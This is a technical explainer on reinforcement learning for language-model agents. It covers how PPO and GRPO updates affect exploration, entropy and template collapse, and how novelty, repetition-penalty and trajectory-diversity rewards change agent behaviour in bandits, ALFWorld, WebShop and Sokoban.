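Reinforcement learning uses an agent's score to update the model's weights, so the model does not have to infer from its prompt what the score means. When Schmied and colleagues trained small models this way on bandits, the models became less greedy. In longer tasks, similar training has often made agents less varied or less responsive to what they read. Task reward can have either effect because it reinforces whatever the agent already does that earns points, whether that is exploring or repeating a familiar routine.

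### How one update works

Schmied and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. The model plays 16 bandits from a pool of 512, for 50 steps each. At every step it writes a chain of thought and an action, so one round produces 800 decisions.
2. The environment returns a payoff for each action. If the text contains no valid action, the program presses a random button and deducts 5 points.
3. For each decision, the program adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the run and subtracts a baseline, which estimates the usual total. The difference is the advantage, $A$.
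4. The update makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely. It applies to the reasoning as well as the action.

The advantage includes later rewards, so it can favour an exploratory press. Suppose the model tries yellow with 45 presses left, and yellow gives 0.9 per press while red gives 0.5. Staying with yellow earns 40.5, compared with 22.5 from red, so the first yellow press gets a large advantage. If yellow gives nothing, trying it once forgoes only the 0.5 from red.

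The update maximises the clipped objective of an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, with an added penalty. Schmied and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(z \mid c)}.$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $z$ the text the model wrote, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ the model that wrote it and $\pi_\theta$ the model after the update. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, there is no further gain from making a text with a positive advantage more than 20% more likely, or one with a negative advantage more than 20% less likely. This limits how much a single lucky run can change the model. The last term, weighted by $\beta = 0.05$, penalises drift from the output of the original model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.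 This penalty helps to preserve the model's general abilities, but it also preserves the model's habits, including greedy ones.

Many later agents use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which replaces the baseline with a comparison between attempts. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a group of eight attempts that each earn 1 or 0, the advantages are:

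| Successes in the group | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, but if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the reward. *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) applies GRPO to agents by giving every action the advantage of the whole attempt. Training therefore makes a pointless repeated action in a successful attempt more likely, along with the useful ones.

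Schmied and colleagues decided against GRPO because they would have had to generate several responses at every step, which multiplies the computation, and return the environment to the same state before each one. Agents trained with GRPO usually avoid these resets by repeating the whole task from the start.

### Results on bandits and tic-tac-toe

Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma2 2B and 9B for 30,000 updates of 128 decisions each. They tested the models at temperature 0 on bandits outside the training pool. The table shows the main results for the 2B model.

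| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage with 10 buttons | 40% | about 52% |
| Frequent choices, 0 to 10 repetitions | 70% | 35% |
| Choices neither frequent nor greedy, 0 to 10 repetitions | 8% | 35% |
| Frequent choices, 0 to 100 repetitions | 96% | 67% |
| Tic-tac-toe, average return against a random player | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Tic-tac-toe, average return against an optimal player | −0.95 | 0.0 |

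Coverage rose modestly, by about one button out of ten. With 20 buttons, it rose by 13 percentage points. In both cases it first fell, at 10,000 updates, and was higher at 20,000 and 30,000. Anyone who stopped at the first check would have concluded that training makes the model greedier. A small part of the early fall may come from the format penalty. Badly formatted actions had been replaced with random presses, which disappeared when the model soon wrote only valid actions.

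Training also weakened frequency bias without removing it. The model copied the repeated button half as often as before when the history contained few repetitions, but still copied it often when there were many. At low repetition, the share of greedy choices rose only from 22% to 30%, and most of the choices that were no longer copies went to other buttons. Some of those buttons were untried and worth testing, but others may have already given low rewards.

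Training lowered the 2B model's regret, but not to UCB's level. The results for the 9B model are unclear. According to the main text, training lowered its regret too, but according to the appendix, the untrained 9B model did better in the same comparison. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the trained model explored more and that 50 steps were too few for it to benefit. They also trained the 2B model to recommend films to users with different tastes. Before training, it did about as well as random choice, and afterwards it came close to a version of UCB designed for such tasks.

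In tic-tac-toe, a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The untrained model's average of 0.15 means it won 15% of games, as Schmied and colleagues describe it, only if it never lost. In their published example the model moves first, and a first player who moves at random against another random player averages about 0.30, so the untrained model may have played worse than chance. A return of 0.0 against the optimal player is the best possible result, since the optimal player never loses. The model trained for 12,000 updates and needed a list of the legal moves in its prompt to get good results.

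The 5-point penalty for invalid actions was necessary at every model size. Training was stable with penalties between 1 and 10 but unstable with a penalty of 100. Training also had to change all the weights. LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added weights, did not improve the 9B and 27B models' decisions.

The 2B model trained without chain of thought barely matched the untrained model with it. The standard limit on reasoning was 256 tokens per step, and lower limits gave poor results. With 512 tokens, the 2B model matched the trained 9B model. But longer reasoning slows training. A 50-step run at 500 tokens per step requires 25,000 tokens, and generating them can take up most of the training time.

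These results show that task reward can reduce greedy behaviour, but they come from small models and simple tasks. Imitating UCB worked better than training on task reward on the same kind of bandit.

### How successful samples crowd out alternatives

Reinforcement learning can also do the opposite and concentrate a model on a few solutions. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, explain this with a simplified version of the training objective. The model maximises its estimated reward minus $\beta$ times its drift from the original model. The best solution gives each possible output $\tau$ a probability proportional to

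$$\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\tau)\, e^{\hat r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the original model. The estimated reward $\hat r$ is 1 for correct outputs that the model happened to sample and 0 for all others, including correct ones that it never sampled.

For example, a model solves a task by route A 30% of the time and by route B 3% of the time, and otherwise fails. Let $\beta$ be such that a reward of 1 multiplies a route's weight by 10. The new probabilities then depend on which routes appeared in the sample:

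| | Route A | Route B | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 3.0% | 67.0% |
| After training, both routes sampled | 75.6% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| After training, only route A sampled | 81.1% | 0.8% | 18.1% |

If both routes appear, both become more likely, and A stays ten times as likely as B. Gai and colleagues call A's larger gain reinforcement bias. It widens the difference between their probabilities but does not by itself eliminate B. That happens through selection bias, because rare solutions are less likely to appear in the sample. In 16 attempts, the model has a 61% chance of missing route B and a 0.3% chance of missing route A. Once B's probability has fallen to 0.8%, the chance of missing it in another 16 attempts is 88%. An agent that nearly always presses red is in the same position, where trying yellow corresponds to route B.

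Gai and colleagues compared a GRPO-trained model with the original model by giving each many attempts at the same problems and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt, the trained model was 9.5 points ahead. Its lead shrank to 0.7 points with 2,048 attempts, and with 8,192 the trained model was 3.8 points behind. The original model could therefore still find some solutions that the trained model almost never produced. This hardly matters to someone who takes a single answer, but it matters more if training will continue, because training can only reinforce solutions that the model still samples.

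An obvious countermeasure is to reward entropy, but its effect depends on the task. Gai and colleagues measured how an entropy bonus changed the success rate over eight attempts:

| Task | Average number of correct solutions | Effect of entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown, easier version | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

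In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and there are often many ways to do so. When a task has few correct solutions, most extra variety consists of wrong answers. Four tasks are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern fits bandits, where choosing uniformly is also a poor strategy.

Gai and colleagues therefore treat right and wrong answers differently. For a correct answer, they add $-\gamma_p \log \pi(y \mid x)$ to the advantage, which is larger for less likely answers. For a wrong answer, they add $\gamma_n \log \pi(y \mid x)$, which lowers the advantage most for unlikely errors. Compared with plain GRPO, this raised success on mathematics problems by 0.2 to 2.9 points with one attempt and by 0.5 to 6.7 points with 64 attempts. The tests all used problems with a single written answer, so they don't show whether the method would help an agent that acts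 over many steps.

### When reasoning narrows the choice of action

Chain of thought is important in bandits, but not in every task. Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen2.5 models with and without written reasoning in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives the success rates in ALFWorld. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Training | 1.5B, reasoning | 1.5B, no reasoning | 7B, reasoning | 7B, no reasoning |
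|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 39.7% | 19.9% | 63.8% | 46.4% |
| PPO | 64.6% | 61.4% | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 83.6% | 77.6% | 86.8% |
| DAPO | 70.5% | 78.9% | 78.7% | 83.2% |

Imitation learning worked much better with reasoning, but agents trained with GRPO or DAPO did better without reasoning in both WebShop and ALFWorld. PPO gave mixed results.

Zhang and Zhang attribute this to what they call exploration contraction. They measured the entropy of only the action's words and found that it was lower after the model had reasoned. Once the model has written "I need to go to the kitchen", it has little choice of next action. It therefore tries fewer different actions during training and settles into a fixed behaviour early.

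The lower entropy is weaker evidence than it seems, because knowing the reasoning should make the action easier to predict even if the agent tried many different actions overall. A model could write a plan to visit the kitchen in one attempt and the bedroom in the next, and its action entropy after each plan would be almost zero. Zhang and Zhang argue that different reasoning texts often lead to the same action, but counting the distinct actions across attempts would test this more directly. The higher success rates without reasoning are better evidence that reasoning hindered the training.

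The remedy has two training stages. In the first, the agent chooses an action and then writes a justification, with a higher temperature at the words where actions diverge. In the second, it reasons before choosing an action, as usual. In ALFWorld, this raised success over plain GRPO from 73% to 83% for the 1.5B model and from 78% to 86% for the 7B model. For the smaller model, raising the temperature for the whole output reached only 75%, and adding an entropy bonus reached 78%, which suggests that much of the variety these two methods added was in the reasoning rather than the actions.

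However, the agents trained with GRPO but without reasoning did about as well as the two-stage agents in ALFWorld. In WebShop, the 7B agent without reasoning did better, at 72.9% against 69%. The main argument for the two-stage method is that its agents keep reasoning, and Zhang and Zhang report that reasoning helps on unfamiliar tasks.

The results may differ from those on bandits because household tasks need less reasoning. A bandit agent must compare numbers in a long history, and reasoning gives it room to do so. In a household task, a trained model can often guess a sensible next action straight from the observation. The algorithm may also matter, since Schmied and colleagues used a form of PPO, and removing the reasoning did not reliably help PPO agents. It is therefore worth training a small model with and without reasoning before choosing.

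### Entropy that rises and falls

In single-answer tasks, entropy usually falls early in reinforcement learning and stays low. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 agents in ALFWorld and WebShop with GRPO and a related algorithm, GiGPO. Entropy fell while the agents learned the required format, but it then rose sharply and fell again, and the cycle repeated.

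They trace the rises to the similarity between successful and failed attempts. Agents' attempts share much of their format and many of their actions, so the model represents them in similar ways internally. An update that makes a failed attempt less likely then also makes similar successful ones less likely. In their analysis, the average log-probability of a group of attempts changes in proportion to

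$$\sum_j A_j c_j,$$

where $c_j$ measures how strongly changing the probability of attempt $j$ also changes that of the others. With one success ($A = 1$, $c = 0.5$) and one failure ($A = -1$, $c = 0.8$), the sum is −0.3, so the attempts become less likely on average. The lost probability spreads over other outputs and entropy rises. The more varied attempts that follow have less effect on one another, which lets the successful ones recover. As the agent concentrates on them, its attempts become similar again and the cycle restarts.

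These entropy surges add variety, but much of it is useless. The agents repeated sentences more often and selected product options that were not on the page. When an attempt with these faults still succeeded, the reward reinforced the faults too, so they often remained after entropy had fallen. In WebShop, the reward of Llama 3.2 1B dropped to zero after one surge, and its training failed completely.

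Li and colleagues reduce the surges by training the model to represent successful and failed attempts differently. A small classifier takes the model's internal state at each token as input and predicts whether the attempt succeeded, and the classifier's error becomes part of the training loss. This improved the average success rate on both tasks in all eight combinations of model and algorithm tested. The gains in WebShop were between 3 and 14 points, apart from the failed run, which recovered to 79.7%.

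*EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses similar swings by controlling entropy directly, in tasks of more than 30 turns with a reward only at the end. The researchers also tried encouraging more entropy in early turns, when the agent should explore, and less in later ones. Entropy in the early turns hardly differed from a run that weighted all turns equally, because the same model parameters control every turn and a change meant for one affects the rest. The agent also performed worse than with equal weighting.

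EPO, short for entropy-regularised policy optimisation, keeps a running average $\bar H$ of the entropy in all earlier updates and penalises any token whose entropy $H$ lies outside a band around it:

$$P = [\kappa_l \bar H - H]_+ + [H - \kappa_r \bar H]_+ .$$

The notation $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa_l$ and $\kappa_r$ set the lower and upper edges of the band. The full objective also contains an ordinary entropy bonus. The weight on the band penalty declines during training.

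The table shows average success after training had settled, on variants of the tasks that the agents had not seen.

| Task and algorithm | Without EPO | With EPO |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, PPO | 39.1% | 96.2% |
| ScienceWorld, GRPO | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| ALFWorld, PPO | 70.9% | 74.3% |
| ALFWorld, GRPO | 63.5% | 75.4% |

EPO's large gain in ScienceWorld came from stabilising an unstable PPO run. GRPO was already at 81% there and barely improved. EPO can therefore prevent a training failure, but it helps much less when training is already stable. Without the band penalty, the PPO agent levelled off at 50 to 60%, so the entropy bonus alone was not enough.

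EPO measures entropy over the whole output, most of which may be reasoning. Steady entropy doesn't guarantee that the agent tries different actions or reacts to what it observes.

### Reasoning that ignores the input

Wang and colleagues show in *RAGEN-2* that stable entropy does not rule out template collapse, in which reasoning stays varied but no longer depends on the task. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, a sentence such as "I should move the box towards the target" fits every level, so an agent can phrase it in many ways without looking at where the box is.

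Retrieval accuracy measures whether the model's reasoning depends on the task. The test takes a batch of $P$ tasks, with several reasoning texts for each, and calculates how likely the model would have been to write each text for every task in the batch. Retrieval accuracy is the share of texts that are most likely under the task that produced them. If the reasoning ignores the task completely, this share falls to $1/P$, or about 1.6% with 64 tasks.

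A finer version estimates the mutual information between input and reasoning. For a text $Z$ written for task $X$, it averages

$$\frac{1}{|Z|}\left[\log p(Z \mid X) - \log \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} p(Z \mid X_j)\right]$$

over the batch, where $|Z|$ is the length of the text. A result near zero means that the text fits its own task no better than the others.

In training, this estimate fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across training runs, its rank correlation with final success was 0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy, so it is a useful warning sign but a rough predictor. It can also miss some failures, since an agent that copies the position of every box into its reasoning and then makes the same move regardless would get a high score. Testers should therefore also check whether the agent's actions change with the input.

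### Why low reward variance causes it, and the remedy

Wang and colleagues explain template collapse by the relative strength of the terms in each update. The task reward pushes the model towards better attempts, while the penalty for drifting and any entropy bonus act on all inputs alike. When an agent's attempts at a task earn almost the same reward, the push from the reward is weak and the other terms dominate. Wang and colleagues prove that the strength of this push is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards for that task.

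The proof assumes that the advantage is the reward minus the mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. If seven attempts earn 0 and one earns 0.01 by chance, that one gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had been the only success. With GRPO, noise is therefore a more likely problem in such groups than a weak training signal.

An experiment in Sokoban supports the link to reward variance. Wang and colleagues sorted tasks by the variance of their rewards and trained four copies of Qwen2.5-3B, each on a different quarter:

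| Tasks used for training | Success | Dependence on input | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The copy trained on the lowest-variance tasks had almost as much entropy as the best copy, but it succeeded about half as often and depended least on the input.

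Their remedy is to update the model only on tasks where its attempts earned clearly different rewards. In each round, the program ranks the tasks by reward variance and keeps tasks from the top of the list until they account for 90% of the total. If four tasks have variances of 6, 3, 0.9 and 0.1, it keeps the first two. Skipping the rest also cut the time per training step by 26 to 41%.

With PPO and Qwen2.5-3B, this filter raised the best success rate in Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, although another comparison in the paper gives 23.6% for the filtered agent. In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses slippery ice, the rate rose from 67.0% to 77.9%. The filter made little difference on two mathematical tasks where the agent already succeeded more than 90% of the time. With GRPO, the filter raised the success rate by 9 points in Sokoban but lowered it by 3 in FrozenLake.

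The filter works only if tasks differ in how informative they are. In the FrozenLake runs where it did harm, all the tasks had similar variances, so it threw away useful data. It also stopped helping when the ice was so slippery that luck caused most of the differences in reward.

When Wang and colleagues kept all the tasks but used only the eight best and eight worst attempts at each, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while dependence on the input fell from 0.83 to 0.20. This result complicates the explanation because it shows that an agent can get better at a task while its reasoning becomes more generic.

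Another drawback for a greedy agent is that the filter drops tasks the agent always fails, because their rewards have zero variance, even though these tasks may need exploration most. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that strict filtering may narrow what the agent explores.

### When task reward widens behaviour and when it narrows it

Training on task reward alone is most likely to make an agent try a wider range of actions when exploring increases reward within the same run and no fixed action works everywhere. The bandits used by Schmied and colleagues meet both conditions. The best button changes from one bandit to the next, so a model cannot succeed by learning to always press the red one, and finding a better button early increases reward for the rest of the run.

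Training on task reward is likely to narrow an agent's behaviour when a familiar routine is enough to succeed. A household agent that usually finds the cup in the kitchen earns no extra reward for knowing what is in the bedroom. This may explain why, in *Look Before You Leap*, training on a task reward reduced the share of checkpoints that Qwen3-4B reached when it explored without a task. An agent can improve at its task while becoming worse at exploring, which is a problem only when the cup is not in its usual place.

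Whether the agent already explores sometimes is just as important. If it tries the better alternative in 20% of attempts, a group of eight has an 83% chance of including at least one such attempt for training to reinforce. If it does so in 1% of attempts, the chance falls to 8%. More attempts per task help, but at that rate a group needs about 300 for a 95% chance.

A short trial before training can show which case applies. The tester runs the agent 20 or more times on each of several tasks and records its actions and rewards.

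| Result of the trial | Likely effect of task reward alone |
|---|---|
| Attempts that explore more earn more | Wider behaviour |
| Rewards vary, but exploring more makes no difference | Narrower behaviour as the agent settles on what works |
| Almost every attempt succeeds in the same way | Little further learning, with a risk of generic reasoning |
| Almost every attempt fails in the same way | Little learning, because no success is available to reinforce |

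During training, the tester should repeat the coverage test on new tasks at several checkpoints, since coverage in the bandit experiment fell before it rose.

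## Adding rewards for exploration and variety

When the task reward alone gives an agent too little reason to explore, a designer can add a reward that directly encourages exploration. The designer has to choose what to reward, whether to use a bonus or a penalty, when to apply it, and how large to make it relative to the task reward.

### A bonus for untried actions

The simplest design rewards the model for trying new actions. When Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma2 models on bandits, they added 1 to the reward the first time the model pressed each button in a run. Coverage, the share of buttons tried, rose from about 50% with ordinary training to 70%, or two more buttons out of ten, and regret fell closer to UCB's.

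With ten buttons, this bonus adds at most 10 to the reward for a run of 50 presses. A model that presses only red still gets 1 for its first press, so trying every button earns 9 more in bonus than trying one. Once the model has pressed all ten, its reward for each further press depends only on the payoff.

A bonus of 1 is large for this task. The buttons' true average payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so trying a new button lowers the expected payoff by at most 0.5 and adds a bonus of 1. Even a model that maximised only its next reward would therefore press all ten. Coverage still stopped at 70%, so training did not teach the model to collect all of an easy reward. The comparison is approximate because the training program also rescales the payoffs.

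This design works only with a short, fixed list of actions. An agent that types commands can always find a new one, for instance by examining the same cupboard in different words, and a bonus for untried actions would reward every variation. Designs for longer tasks therefore often base the bonus on what the environment returns.

### A penalty for learning nothing new

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* charges the agent for every observation that it has already received in the current run:

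$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} - \gamma \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\,o_{t+1} \in \{o_1, \ldots, o_t\}\,\big].$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the new observation matches an earlier one word for word, and 0 otherwise. The penalty $\gamma$ is 1/40 of the reward for success.

In ALFWorld, the simulated household, every impossible action returns the message "Nothing happens." The first such message in a run is new, so the agent receives no penalty. After that, it receives a penalty of $\gamma$ for any impossible action, even one it has not tried before. The penalty thus discourages impossible actions in general as well as exact repeats.

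To isolate the penalty's effect, the researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one with the penalty and one without. Both copies trained with PPO for 100 updates, using the same random seed and the same games, and then played the same 128 test episodes.

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Steps that repeat an observation | 59.3% | 37.0% |
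| Repeated observations in failed runs | 72% | 56% |
| Different locations visited | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Runs in which the agent sees the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% |
| Impossible actions per run, after the first | 9.9 | 4.7 |

In one game from a separate set of unfamiliar rooms, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. Both copies of the agent picked up the mug within three steps. The copy trained with the penalty took the mug to the fridge and finished in eight steps. The other went to the sink and never cooled it, and 31 of its 50 steps returned "Nothing happens."

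Repeats also became rarer in failed runs, so they did not decline just because successful runs are short and leave little time for them. The copy with the penalty also searched more widely before its success rate rose. After 50 updates, it repeated 51.5% of its observations, compared with 66.1% for the copy without it, while both still succeeded in about 21% of their training runs.

The 18.7-point difference in success is about three times the error expected from 128 episodes. Each copy was trained only once, so luck in training could still account for part of it. The effect on repetition may also depend on the task. In WebShop, the simulated online shop, a fully trained agent with the penalty repeated itself in 40.8% of steps, compared with 43.3% for one trained with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state. Going back to a page of search results is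 often sensible, which may explain the small difference.

Matching observations word for word works in ALFWorld because its messages come from fixed templates. If each message contained the time, every observation would count as new and the penalty would never apply. The method would also be useless in a bandit whose only observation is a payoff of 0 or 1, because once both payoffs have appeared, every press repeats an observation, whichever button the agent chooses. The penalty would also apply when an agent has good reason to repeat an observation, such as checking the same status twice while waiting for a program to finish.

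### Bonus or penalty

When every run has the same length, rewarding new observations has the same effect as penalizing repeated ones. The total rewards differ by a constant, which disappears when training subtracts the baseline. In Schmied and colleagues' bandits, for example, subtracting 1 for each repeated button would have been equivalent to adding 1 for each new one.

Runs of varying length break this equivalence, because a bonus pays the agent to keep going. Suppose that one run solves the task in 8 steps, all with new observations, while another wanders for 50 steps and fails, with 30 new observations and 20 repeats. If success is worth 1, the totals are:

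| Design | Quick success | Long failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1/40 per new observation | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| Penalty of 1/40 per repeat | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Bonus of 1/10 per new observation | 1.80 | 3.00 |
| Penalty of 1/10 per repeat | 1.00 | −2.00 |

With a bonus of 1/10, wandering earns more than solving the task. The penalty favours the quick success at either size, but an agent can limit its losses by ending the run. An agent cannot do this in ALFWorld, where a run ends only with success or at the step limit. A coding agent that can declare its work finished, however, might learn to stop too early.

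### Scaling the reward by the outcome

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DPEPO*, make the value of a new action depend on whether the attempt succeeded. Their agent acts in up to four copies of the same environment at once and sees the results from all of them. The attempt counts as a success if any copy reaches the goal. Each step earns

$$R_{\text{step}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\alpha_1^{\,a} + \alpha_2^{\,b} + \alpha_3^{\,c} + \alpha_4^{\,d}\big),$$

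where the exponents count four kinds of repetition:

- $a$ counts earlier uses of the same action in the same copy.
- $b$ counts duplicates among the actions that the agent takes at this step.
- $c$ counts earlier occurrences of the same action from the same state in that copy.
- $d$ counts the other copies in which that state and action have already occurred together.

The terms with $a$, $c$ and $d$ are averages over the copies in use, and Zhang and colleagues set their bases to 0.8. The first two terms form the diverse-action reward, and the last two form the state-transition reward. A step with no repetition earns 2, and the reward falls towards 0 as repeats accumulate.

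The program multiplies the advantage of the whole attempt by $R_{\text{step}}$ if that advantage is positive, and by $2 - R_{\text{step}}$ otherwise. For a group in which half the attempts succeed, so that the advantages are 1 and −1, this gives:

| Action | In a successful attempt | In a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| New | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Repeated three times before, from the same state | 1.51 | −0.49 |

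The step reward only scales the advantage, so it can never reinforce a failed attempt. But a new action in a failed attempt is not penalized, even if it caused the failure. The step reward also has no effect when an agent fails every attempt, because the advantage is then 0. The penalty for repeated observations still works in that case, because it doesn't depend on success.

The measured benefit is small. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B trained with the two diversity rewards, trained without them, and after only the initial imitation-training stage.

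| Test | Imitation only | Full training without diversity rewards | With diversity rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 93.6% | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 97.8% | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 66.5% | 66.3% | 66.6% |
| ScienceWorld, new variants | 62.2% | 65.7% | 66.5% |
| ScienceWorld, new kinds of task | 48.1% | 49.9% | 51.0% |

The largest gain is 2.2 points, which is three tasks if the test had 140, as the percentages suggest. In ScienceWorld, removing one of the two rewards did more harm on average than removing both, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. Zhang and colleagues' plots do show fewer repeated actions and transitions with the rewards. The agent may therefore have become less repetitive without solving many more tasks, as it already solved nearly all the household ones. Most of its large lead over ordinary GRPO,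 which reached 77.5% in ALFWorld, comes from the imitation stage and the parallel copies.

### Letting the reward fade

A novelty reward can also shrink as the agent gets to know its environment. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *3SPO*, reward a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with

$$R = w\,R_{\text{novel}} + (0.5 - w)\,[S(s) - S(s')] + 0.5\,R_{\text{success}}, \qquad w = 0.5\,e^{-kN}.$$

The novelty reward $R_{\text{novel}}$ is 1 if $s'$ has not yet occurred in the run and 0 otherwise. The score $S$ is high for states from which the agent has rarely succeeded, so the middle term rewards moving to a state from which it has succeeded more often. $N$ counts the earlier runs through $s$, and $k$ sets how fast the novelty weight declines. Novelty counts for as much as success when $s$ is unfamiliar, but the middle term outweighs it once $s$ is familiar.

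Training compares the rewards of up to eight actions tried from the same state, then immediately updates the model. The novelty reward therefore affects the update only when some of those actions lead to new states and others do not. If they all lead to new states, they all receive the same novelty reward, which cancels out in the comparison.

Removing the novelty reward lowered the success rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B in ALFWorld from 95.4% to 88.4%. In WebShop, task score and success rate fell by an average of 6.8 points. Han and colleagues conclude that the novelty reward prevents repetitive loops, but they did not measure repetition.

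The ablation probably overstates the value of novelty itself. In an unfamiliar state, $w$ is close to 0.5 and the middle term has almost no weight. Without the novelty reward, the agent gets hardly any feedback there until it completes the task. Some of the 7 points may come from this missing feedback, which another reward might have provided.

A different ablation gives clearer evidence for novelty. When Han and colleagues fixed $w$ at 0.5, success in ALFWorld fell by only 2.5 points, to 92.9%. If they applied the formula as written, this setting removes the middle term, so the agent reached that rate with only a constant novelty reward and the success reward. Removing the middle term while novelty continued to fade lowered success by 8.1 points. Han and colleagues read this larger drop as proof that the state score matters most, but it may only show that the agent needs some reward for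 intermediate steps.

### Rewarding different routes

An agent can avoid every repeat within a run and still solve each task the same way every time. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, reward differences between whole attempts, and the designer specifies which differences count. They describe each attempt $i$ with a list of numbers $z_i$, called a descriptor. For example, a location descriptor for ALFWorld records the share of the agent's moves to each place. A route through the countertop, dresser and cabinet has a third of its moves at each, and a route through the toilet and cabinet has half at each. The distance between these two descriptors is 0.71.

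Adding one diversity score to every attempt in a group would have no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Fu and colleagues therefore give each attempt its own credit, the average distance to the other $G - 1$ attempts:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} d(z_i, z_j).$$

They standardise these credits within the group, as GRPO does with rewards, and add them to the advantage, weighted by $\lambda$. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld with the location descriptor. The variety column gives the average distance between successful attempts at the same task.

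| Weight $\lambda$ | Success | Variety of locations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (GiGPO alone) | 91.6% | 0.086 |
| 0.1 | 92.1% | 0.094 |
| 0.3 | 90.5% | 0.132 |
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 0.136 |

Variety rose by more than half at a weight of 0.3, and the loss in success is small enough to be chance. Rewarding variety in the types of action, such as opening, taking or inspecting, lowered success further, to 86.8%. With another measure of variety, based on the determinant of a similarity matrix, rewarding variety of actions did not lower success, but rewarding variety of locations lowered it by almost 4 points. Fu and colleagues trained each version once, so these results don't show which kind of variety reduces success less.

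In a task that required putting a spray bottle in a cabinet, the ordinary GiGPO agent took the same route in seven of eight attempts. The agent trained for variety used three routes, one a step shorter, and both agents succeeded every time. Discouraging repeated words as the model writes did not have this effect. Two common settings left the variety of locations at 0.087 and 0.090, so an agent can evidently reword its reasoning and still go to the same places.

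Fu and colleagues also tested whether the extra routes were useful, using 15 tasks with at least two verified solutions. When they told the agent to avoid a location, the success rate was 77.1% for GiGPO and 85.4% for the agent trained for variety. When they made a location unavailable, the rates were 77.9% and 85.4%. On the unchanged tasks, GiGPO did slightly better, at 99.2% against 97.5%. Training for variety therefore appears to help when the usual route fails, though with only 15 tasks, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

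### How large to make the reward

When choosing the size of an added reward or penalty, it helps to estimate its total over a typical run and compare that with the reward for success. For example, early in training, the agent without a penalty for repeated observations repeated about 33 of them per run. At that rate, a penalty on each repeat would add up to about 33 times its size.

| Penalty per repeat, as a share of the success reward | Cost of 33 repeats, in success rewards | Result of training |
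|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3.3 | Unstable |
| 1/40 | 0.8 | Clear improvement |
| 1/100 | 0.3 | No better than without a penalty |

With the best of the three penalty sizes, the total penalty for a typical run of loops is slightly smaller than the reward for a success. Three values tested on one set of tasks do not establish a rule, but the same calculation gives a starting point for setting the penalty in a new environment. An agent with 500 steps instead of 50 would need a smaller penalty per step to keep the total the same.

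If training instead standardises the added reward, as Fu and colleagues do, the credits have the same spread whether the attempts differ a lot or hardly at all, so $\lambda$ alone sets the strength. In a group of eight, the most unusual attempt can receive a credit of up to 2.65, which adds 0.79 to its advantage when $\lambda = 0.3$. If only one of the eight attempts succeeds, each failure has a task advantage of −0.38, so an unusual failure can have a positive total, and training then makes it more likely. Any $\lambda$ below about 0.14 prevents this in such a group, ignoring GiGPO's separate step-level term.

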